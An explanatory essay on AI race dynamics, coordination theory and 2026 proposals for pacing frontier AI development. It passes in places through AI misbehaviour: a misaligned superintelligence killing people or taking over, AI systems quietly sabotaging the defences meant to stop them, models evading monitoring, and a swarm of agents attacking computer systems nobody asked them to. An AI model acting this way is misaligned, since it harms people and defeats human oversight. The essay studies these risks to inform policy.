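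Mowshowitz has a different complaint, which is that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He had written in an earlier post that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's approach may succeed and spread if the remaining problems mainly require skill and conscientious work. But if they are much harder, the result could be a disaster even if every company matched Anthropic's standards.

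### What the companies have promised and done

The argument that someone else will do it also appears in the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set safeguards for each level of capability and promised a pause if they weren't ready in time. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

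OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

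Without this last condition, such clauses could start a race to the bottom. If each company could match the least careful one, a single reckless release might lower everyone's standards. Requiring a company to stay safer than the least careful one prevents it from becoming the worst, but it can still lower its standards most of the way to a reckless rival's. The company also judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased.

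In 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh cites this as a case of a company weakening its safety policy because of competition. Anthropic also revised the policy three times between late April and early July, so a rival could not safely treat any version as a lasting promise. Frequent revision makes promises less believable, and a conditional pause depends on others believing them.

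Yet within the same year Anthropic held back more than it had promised to. According to Zarkesh, it delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company had said in October that it would produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

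Anthropic made sacrifices to take these steps, though no rule required them, so they are better evidence of its intentions than the wording of its policy. But pausing releases is a limited restraint, because the company can keep using its newest models for its own research. Delaying a training run restrains capabilities more directly.

Some employees doubt that such measures are enough. Axios reported in November 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If the doubters are right, the careful company's risk in the worked example may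 be close to its rival's, which would remove most of the reason to stay in the race.

### Whether replaceability is an excuse

A company may still be wrong to take part in a harmful race even if rivals would do the same damage without it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can claim to have made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover replies that each is still responsible for a share of the harm, however small. A company that slightly speeds up the race for everyone is similarly responsible for its share.

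In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit responds more directly to the excuse that someone else would have done it. He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, since the other's shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Two equally reckless AI companies therefore can't each excuse themselves by saying the other would have caused the same harm.

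A careful company usually also claims that if it stops, someone *worse* will take its place, so its participation makes a disaster less likely. Neither of Parfit's gunmen can say that his shot improved the victim's chances. Parfit's argument therefore counts against a company that is no safer than its rivals, but it doesn't settle the case of one that is safer.

Alexander relied on this difference in his answer to Buterin, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. He still preferred a mutual pause, ideally among everyone and otherwise among the most careful companies, and accepted that the companies might not agree to one. But he didn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining failed. Similarly, he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He supports nuclear disarmament, but not by one country while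 its enemies keep their weapons. He votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and he stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people don't dominate it.

Pace answered with analogies in which the better side creates the same danger as the worse one. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a company working on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

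Alexander's analogies fit best if a victory for the careful side would be fairly safe. Ukraine doesn't risk destroying the world by defending itself, but a careful AI company might. The Mexican example assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, which Plan A would provide and Plan C lacks, so the example is a better guide for governments than for a company whose rivals nobody can stop. The employee's choice is closer to the real dispute, and the right choice depends on how much safer the company really is. Mowshowitz thinks there is also something inherently wrong with building a thing that might kill everyone, although he doesn't usually judge actions by fixed moral rules.

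Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) considers what people should do when each person's best choice depends on what the others do. In one example, two people can each push a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth nothing. This is a stag hunt, so both may choose not to push and miss the better result. Regan argues that each person should first find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave.

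On Regan's view, a careful AI company shouldn't simply assume that its rivals won't stop. After the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, each had good reason to make the others a definite offer. If some refused, the willing companies could still decide together whether to pause, slow down or stay ahead. A six-month lead over those that refused would give them time for a useful pause, but they could do very little with a lead of a few weeks.

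## Which technologies need everyone's cooperation and which do not

Only some technologies need global coordination to be used well, and which ones do depends largely on how separate efforts add up. A few willing countries or companies can solve some problems by themselves, but other problems remain until every country or company cooperates.

### Three ways in which efforts add up

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Clean air is an example. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can instead equal the smallest contribution or the largest. If *n* countries contribute *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ, the amount *X* that everyone receives is

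Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Summed: *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ

Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Suppose that five countries can each contribute either 10 units or nothing.

| Type of good | One country contributes | Four contribute | All five contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Summed | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Best shot | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose contributing costs a country 10 and the full amount of the good is worth 30 to each country, with smaller amounts worth proportionately less. Each of the three rules then produces a different game.

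A weakest-link good creates a stag hunt. A country gains 20 by contributing if the other four do and loses 10 if any of them doesn't, so the countries mainly need confidence in each other. A summed good creates a prisoner's dilemma. A country's own contribution supplies a fifth of the total, which is worth only 6 to it, so it loses 4 by contributing whatever the others do, even though each country would gain 20 if all five contributed. A best-shot good resembles the game of chicken. A country gains 20 by contributing if nobody else will, but it would rather let another country contribute and gain 30.

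Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Their players chose one after another, which makes a weakest-link good easier to supply because later players don't have to guess what earlier ones did. Free-riding also does less harm with a best-shot good, because four of the five countries in the example can contribute nothing and everyone still gets the full benefit.

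### Smallpox, greenhouse gases and asteroids

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global problems into similar classes. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good. People caught smallpox only from other people, so the virus would die out if every country stopped its spread, but one country that failed could reinfect the rest. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the WHO had no power to stop.

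A weak link may therefore want to contribute but be unable to. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) notes that this gives every country a reason to support the others' development and stability. Barrett still counts smallpox among the relatively easy cases. Once it was gone, countries could stop vaccinating against it, so they all gained from eradicating it. Eradicating polio may bring a smaller benefit, because for technical reasons it might never be safe to stop vaccinating.

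Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a summed good, meaning that the benefit depends on the total cut across all countries. An agreement can work without Monaco, which emits too little to affect the total much. But each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and receives only a small part of the benefit.

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, meaning that one successful effort protects everyone. NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit by crashing into it. A large country would lose far more in an impact than it would spend on preventing one, so it has reason to act even if nobody helps. The main danger is that several capable countries each wait for another to pay.

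A best-shot good can also go unsupplied if the people who could provide it don't need it. Barrett observed in 2006 that researchers had developed effective vaccines for diseases found all over the world but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries.

### How a partial agreement became universal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, even though protecting the ozone layer is a summed good and game theory suggests that countries would free-ride. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals the treaty originally covered, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

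Barrett credits the treaty's trade sanctions. Once enough countries had signed, they restricted trade with countries that stayed out or didn't comply. Suppose that in the five-country example each member's sanctions cost an outsider 1.5. A country saves 4 by staying out. If only two others have joined, it loses 3 in trade, so it does better to stay out. If three have joined, it loses 4.5, so it does better to join. Once all five have joined, none gains by leaving.

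Sanctions have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country does better by cooperating if enough others do, but the first three countries still have to begin. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly finds that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game at best. A treaty can help countries begin by taking effect only when enough of them have signed, so that none has to start alone.

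Payments can bring in countries that sanctions alone would not. Since the early 1990s, richer members of the Montreal Protocol have paid into a fund that covers the extra cost to poorer countries of replacing the chemicals. In the example, a country that had to spend 14 instead of 10 would save 8 by staying out and lose only 6 in trade. If the other four each paid it 1, it would join, and each of them would gain 6 from its joining.

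The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had much weaker incentives. It limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could free-ride, and the wealthy countries had little assurance that their efforts would solve the problem. Barrett complained that it gave countries almost no reason to comply. The 2015 Paris Agreement includes nearly every country, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

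Anomaly thinks this comparison omits an important difference, that CFCs had cheap, effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not. If contributing cost 7 in the example, a country would save only 1 by staying out, and sanctions by a single member would be enough to bring in the others. If it cost 16, a country would save 10 by staying out, more than it would lose from sanctions by all four others, even though every country would be better off by 14 if all contributed. Cheaper substitutes can therefore help an agreement as much as harsher penalties. The success of the Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a coalition can grow when restraint costs little, but weaker evidence that it can when restraint costs a lot.

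### When one mistake is enough

Countries sometimes need to agree on what nobody should do. If a single release of a pathogen could cause a pandemic, everyone's safety depends on the least careful laboratory, so restraint is a weakest-link good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such restraint can fail even if everyone means well and nobody is competing.

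They imagine *N* actors, each able to do something that would affect everyone. Each wants to do it only if it would be good for the world, but may misjudge this. If the act is in fact harmful, and each actor independently thinks it good with probability *p*, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*

| Number of actors | Someone acts if *p* = 0.1 | Someone acts if *p* = 0.05 |
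|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

When any one actor can go ahead alone, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is far too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859, Thomas Austin, a farmer who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

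An actor that gives up the option alone barely lowers the risk, from 88 to 86 per cent with 20 actors and *p* at 0.1. The formula assumes that the actors' mistakes are independent. If all 20 relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistakes, the risk would be only 10 per cent. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so the risk for them probably lies between 10 and 88 per cent.

Actors can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, by requiring a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or by agreeing to let the group decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes the last approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, though that person could still make mistakes. None of these remedies needs a central authority,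 but everyone in the group has to follow them, because if only 19 of the 20 accept a rule, the last one can still act alone.

Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite problem. If any of 20 actors can veto a good initiative, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it bad, someone will block it 88 per cent of the time. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without society's consent more generally. Waiting for agreement makes most sense when the harm would be large and irreversible and a good idea would lose little from delay.

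### Bostrom's urn

The unilateralist's curse can arise among just a few well-meaning actors. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom also considers people with worse motives. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one mainly through luck. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

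| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make at home |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than expected |
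| 0 | People use a technology without knowing that it will cause a disaster | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

In a Type-1 world, safety is a weakest-link good, and the links are people. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few people could be enough to cause the destruction. States would therefore have to stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. At about 140 dollars per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Every state would have to take part, as with the easily made nuclear bombs.

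Policing doesn't help much with Type-2a problems, because the dangerous actors are the states themselves. They would need a reliable way to make and enforce agreements with each other. But there are few of them, so a change of attitude in two or three governments could greatly reduce the danger. In Type-2b problems, the harm is the sum of what many actors do. States may need global governance to stop free-riding, but they can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

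Coordination does not prevent Type 0 disasters, because even actors who trusted each other completely would go ahead with a technology whose danger they had not noticed. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. More careful research could have prevented that mistake, but a treaty that allowed the test would not have. If scientists suspect a hidden danger but hurry because they fear a rival, the problem becomes Type 2a.

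Bostrom concludes that only two changes could protect civilization against vulnerabilities in general: extremely effective policing within states, and governance strong enough to settle the most serious disputes between them. He says almost nothing about whether their benefits would outweigh their harms. They could help despots prevent rebellion or produce a bad singleton (a single top-level authority over the world). Better surveillance could also make wars between states worse, because governments with tight control over their people can mobilise them more fully.

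Another objection is that people should wait until they have drawn a black ball. Bostrom replies that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. But a later government could switch it on for its own purposes, so people would face some risk of tyranny even if no one ever drew a black ball.

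### Defence in place of agreement

If people could protect themselves against a dangerous technology, they wouldn't need to stop everyone who might misuse it. Bostrom recommends slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts this is enough if attackers keep their advantage over defenders. Buterin is more hopeful. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies that don't require people to hand more power to a central authority. He points out that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves, for example when governments fund risky research on viruses.

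Buterin's best-developed example is airborne disease. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut transmission to a quarter, and that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it to a third of what remained. A modest boost to people's immune systems would reduce the remainder by a third. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink.

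These measures change how much each actor's safety depends on others. Preventing every release of a pathogen is a weakest-link good, because one failure anywhere is enough to defeat it, but a city can filter its own air whatever other cities do. Designing a vaccine is a best-shot good if the designer publishes the instructions, because others can then make it too. Buterin admits that such work is often hard to fund, because nobody can charge everyone who benefits. He suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

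Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, in one ending, a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argues that defenders with AI of their own could make such an attack too unreliable to attempt, on three conditions:

- Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run the world's physical security.
- The leading AI can't disable all their defences at once by hacking.
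- It doesn't control information so completely that people stop wanting to defend themselves.

All three are much less likely if one actor gets far ahead, which gives Buterin another reason to oppose a race by the "good guys". He also wants powerful AI to arrive more slowly so that defenders have more time to prepare.

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that protection is preferable where it works, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He fears that defenders six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, since it could sabotage their work or find an attack they hadn't considered. Tom Davidson disagreed in the same discussion. He expects an AI to need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so defenders six months behind might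 still have time.

Another participant, Abram Demski, raised the more basic objection that people would depend on the attackers to design their defences, because all the best AI systems in the scenario are on the same side. Those systems could quietly do poor work on any defence that would stop them. This objection applies much more strongly to defences against a superintelligence than to defences against terrorists. Air filters work the same way whoever releases the virus, and people can install them before any superintelligence exists.

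Buterin doesn't expect defence to replace agreement entirely. If powerful AI comes soon, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time. He calls this a temporary measure, because anything a supercomputer can do now will probably be possible on a laptop in about five years. Kokotajlo favours international coordination because he thinks attack generally beats defence in AI. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what a delay should achieve, and Buterin wants it mainly to give people time to build defences.

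### How AI harms differ

AI can cause several kinds of harm, and they don't all require the same amount of cooperation.

| Harm | How efforts add up | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | Weakest link for keeping dangerous models from spreading, mostly local for defence | Everyone able to release such a model, unless defence keeps up |
| Accidents with local effects | Mostly local | The companies and government of one country |
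| Loss of control over a very powerful AI | Weakest link or best shot, depending on whether a safe AI can protect people from an unsafe one | Disputed |
| Unequal gains | Mostly summed | The countries where most of the gains arise |

If a model can help a small group build a biological weapon, one developer that lets anyone download it can undo the caution of all the others. This is a Type-1 vulnerability if the weapon is destructive enough and people can't defend themselves. Buterin warns against treating open models as simply bad, because defenders need them too and because such models keep any one actor from getting too far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees with him on that point. The case for restricting a particular model therefore depends on how much it helps attackers before defenders can adapt.

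Preventing most accidents takes much less coordination. If an AI system makes mistakes in a hospital, the hospital's country can require better testing even if no other country does. Its companies may complain that foreign rivals have lower costs, but its patients will still be safer. An accident needs a global response only if its effects can cross borders, as when a faulty system damages computers around the world.

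A government can also share the gains from AI among its own citizens without other countries' cooperation. Sharing them between countries depends on the total that rich countries contribute, so each contribution helps a little and no single country is indispensable. But if companies respond to taxes by moving abroad, countries may have to agree on a minimum tax rate to keep from undercutting each other. None of this helps if one country uses AI to dominate the rest, because it could then ignore any agreement about sharing.

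Loss of control of AI is the most disputed case. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability. If any developer's AI could escape and cause a catastrophe, safety is a weakest-link good, and every developer able to build such an AI has to be careful. Davidson's view is closer to treating safety as a best-shot good. He thinks that if defence is feasible, people should be much happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment. Kokotajlo's position is in between, since he thinks less powerful misaligned systems might be tolerable as long as the most powerful ones are safe.

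If safety is a weakest-link good, the risk rises with the number of developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that its superintelligence is safe to release. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 27 per cent with three developers and 88 per cent with 20. Three companies in one country could prevent this by agreeing to check each other's work, without a global treaty. If the necessary computing power becomes as cheap as Buterin expects, such an agreement would protect people only until others could build the same thing.

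## What would make an agreement on AI hold

A company or country that has agreed to slow AI development may be tempted to speed up secretly while the others keep their word. To hold, an agreement has to do five things:

1. Define exactly what the parties must not do.
2. Detect a breach before it pays off.
3. Make a breach cost more than it gains.
4. Include everyone who could otherwise overtake the parties.
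5. Give each party a reason to stay.

By early December 2026, companies and politicians had proposed ways to do most of this, but neither the United States nor China had a law limiting how fast anyone could develop AI.

### What to limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. Suppose a rule covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, training a model that size would take 30,000 chips about three months, which would be hard to hide. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and the rule would not have covered them.

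A company could instead limit the computing power it uses to make AI more capable, and use the rest for safety research and serving customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition of such work that companies can't escape by relabelling what they do. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They treat activities that need very little computing power as negligible, so a company could still look for better methods through theory and small experiments.

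OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies limit a result of training. Each would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measures, and wouldn't cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. If a text has *N* words and the model gave the *i*-th word a probability *pᵢ* of coming next, then

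perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), where *n* = *N*

A model that gives every word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one.

A company can raise its model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A less obvious trick would be to give one word in a hundred a probability of one in ten billion. This would raise a model's perplexity from 4 to about 5, although it would predict the other 99 words as well as before. Larsen and colleagues think people would probably notice gross cheating if auditors read the company's training code and data, and trained the model a little further to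 bring out hidden abilities. But companies sometimes change their training methods for good reasons, and it may then be unclear whether they are cheating.

Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this as one of three drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his 4 December reply to Pachocki. He also published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's (loss is the logarithm of perplexity). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable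 model first.

Kaplan names two other drawbacks. Companies can worsen their loss figures at almost no cost, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models stray from what people intend. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are also difficult to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

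Because unused progress can build up under most limits, Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into training methods. Otherwise, a company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole its methods, could quickly bring its AI close to where AI would have been without the limit. They still think a perplexity limit alone would be worthwhile if a reasonable third party ruled on disputes, because it would gain time and give companies a standard to improve.

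### Catching a breach and making it costly

Suppose a company gains *g* for each month that it secretly races, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching it in any month. It will race for 1/*q* months on average before they catch it, so cheating loses the company money on average only if the penalty is greater than *g*/*q*. The table assumes that each month of racing is worth 1 billion dollars.

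| Chance of detection each month | Average time before detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | 2 billion dollars |
| 20% | 5 months | 5 billion dollars |
| 5% | 20 months | 20 billion dollars |

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. Two independent checks that each have a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat have a 36 per cent chance together, which lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating from 5 billion dollars to about 2.8 billion. Higher penalties can't always make up for slow detection, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court can collect a fine from a company whose AI has escaped control or given it decisive power.

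Chip accounting would be one such check. An inspectorate would record who buys each advanced chip and confirm that the chips are where their owners claim. It would have few companies to watch, since Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominate the supply. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But inspectors who knew where the chips were still wouldn't know what they were being used for, because the same chips can be used to train a new model, serve customers or test safety. Chip accounting also becomes less useful as training requires fewer chips. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years.

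Inspectors inside the companies could find out what the chips are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they monitor how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested such an arrangement at Anthropic in October 2026. It found that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

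METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim, to avoid helping other developers speed up, is reasonable, but a rival deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement would have to trust METR. The parties could instead choose the evaluators together and let them see everything, but have them publish only whether each company had kept within the limits.

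Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that such supervision works because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees do, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the AI industry pays them as well as its own staff, they may come to serve its interests. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. A government could reduce both problems by paying evaluators from a tax on all frontier companies and barring them from working for a company soon after inspecting it.

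Incident reports can reveal dangers that inspectors miss and persuade rivals that a danger is real. For example, Amodei called for slower development partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But a company that expects punishment for every incident has a reason to hide incidents, so it helps to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

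A government can punish a domestic company by blocking its next model, fining it or making it liable for damage. States have weaker options against each other. They can withhold chips or resume the AI race. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to threaten China with, but it could offer to relax the restrictions.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

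Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that promise not to seek nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. The leader would share some of its discoveries, and the laggard would stop pursuing the most dangerous kind of technology.

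They argue that sharing knowledge can work where payments fail. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour it.

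In their model, if the rewards of winning are high, rivals can sometimes avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simpler example shows why. Suppose the winner of a race gets 10 and the laggard has a probability *w* of winning. The leader can offer the laggard technology in return for dropping out. The technology is worth 3 to the laggard, and sharing it reduces the leader's own payoff by 1. The laggard accepts if 3 is at least 10*w*, so it would rather race if its chance of winning is above 30 per cent. The leader gains from the deal if 10*w* is at least 1, so it won't make the offer if the laggard's chance is below 10 per cent. If both also fear that a race would end in disaster, the range in which they can agree is wider.

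Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. One reason is that a leader can seldom profit from a discovery without turning it into a product, which reveals the discovery. That reason is less reassuring now that AI companies can use unreleased models to speed up their own research.

The nuclear record is encouraging but hard to interpret. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them, but so did other things, including protection by nuclear-armed allies. But some scholars worry that civilian assistance has also helped weapons technology spread, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

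The danger may be greater with AI, because a training method that makes a model better at medicine may also make it better at hacking or at AI research. Sharing the method could help the laggard cheat, or help someone outside the agreement who steals it. Sharing medical discoveries or access to a finished model would be safer. But access wouldn't help the laggard resume racing, and the leader could later cut it off, so the laggard would have less protection if the leader broke its word.

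### What companies and governments did in 2026

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July called for tools to slow AI, and most proposals for using such tools came that autumn. The table lists the main steps chronologically. September's hotline is placed by month because its exact date is uncertain.

| Date | Step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes three steps, and Anthropic commits to the first | Anthropic, by its own promise |
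| September | The White House takes steps towards an incident hotline with China | Nobody has to slow down |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The signatories, but without legal force |
| 22 November | OpenAI proposes common limits based on perplexity | Nobody |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, and Anthropic adopts a waiting period | Anthropic, by an experiment it can end |
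| 4 December | Kaplan proposes additional measures, with three proposals already before Congress | Nobody unless Congress passes a law |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order, but the first is the only one Anthropic could take on its own.

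Under the White House Accord, companies should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no limit on pace and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Zachary Basu, Axios, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start". At the time, the vice president praised the government for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive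 order and industry accord*).

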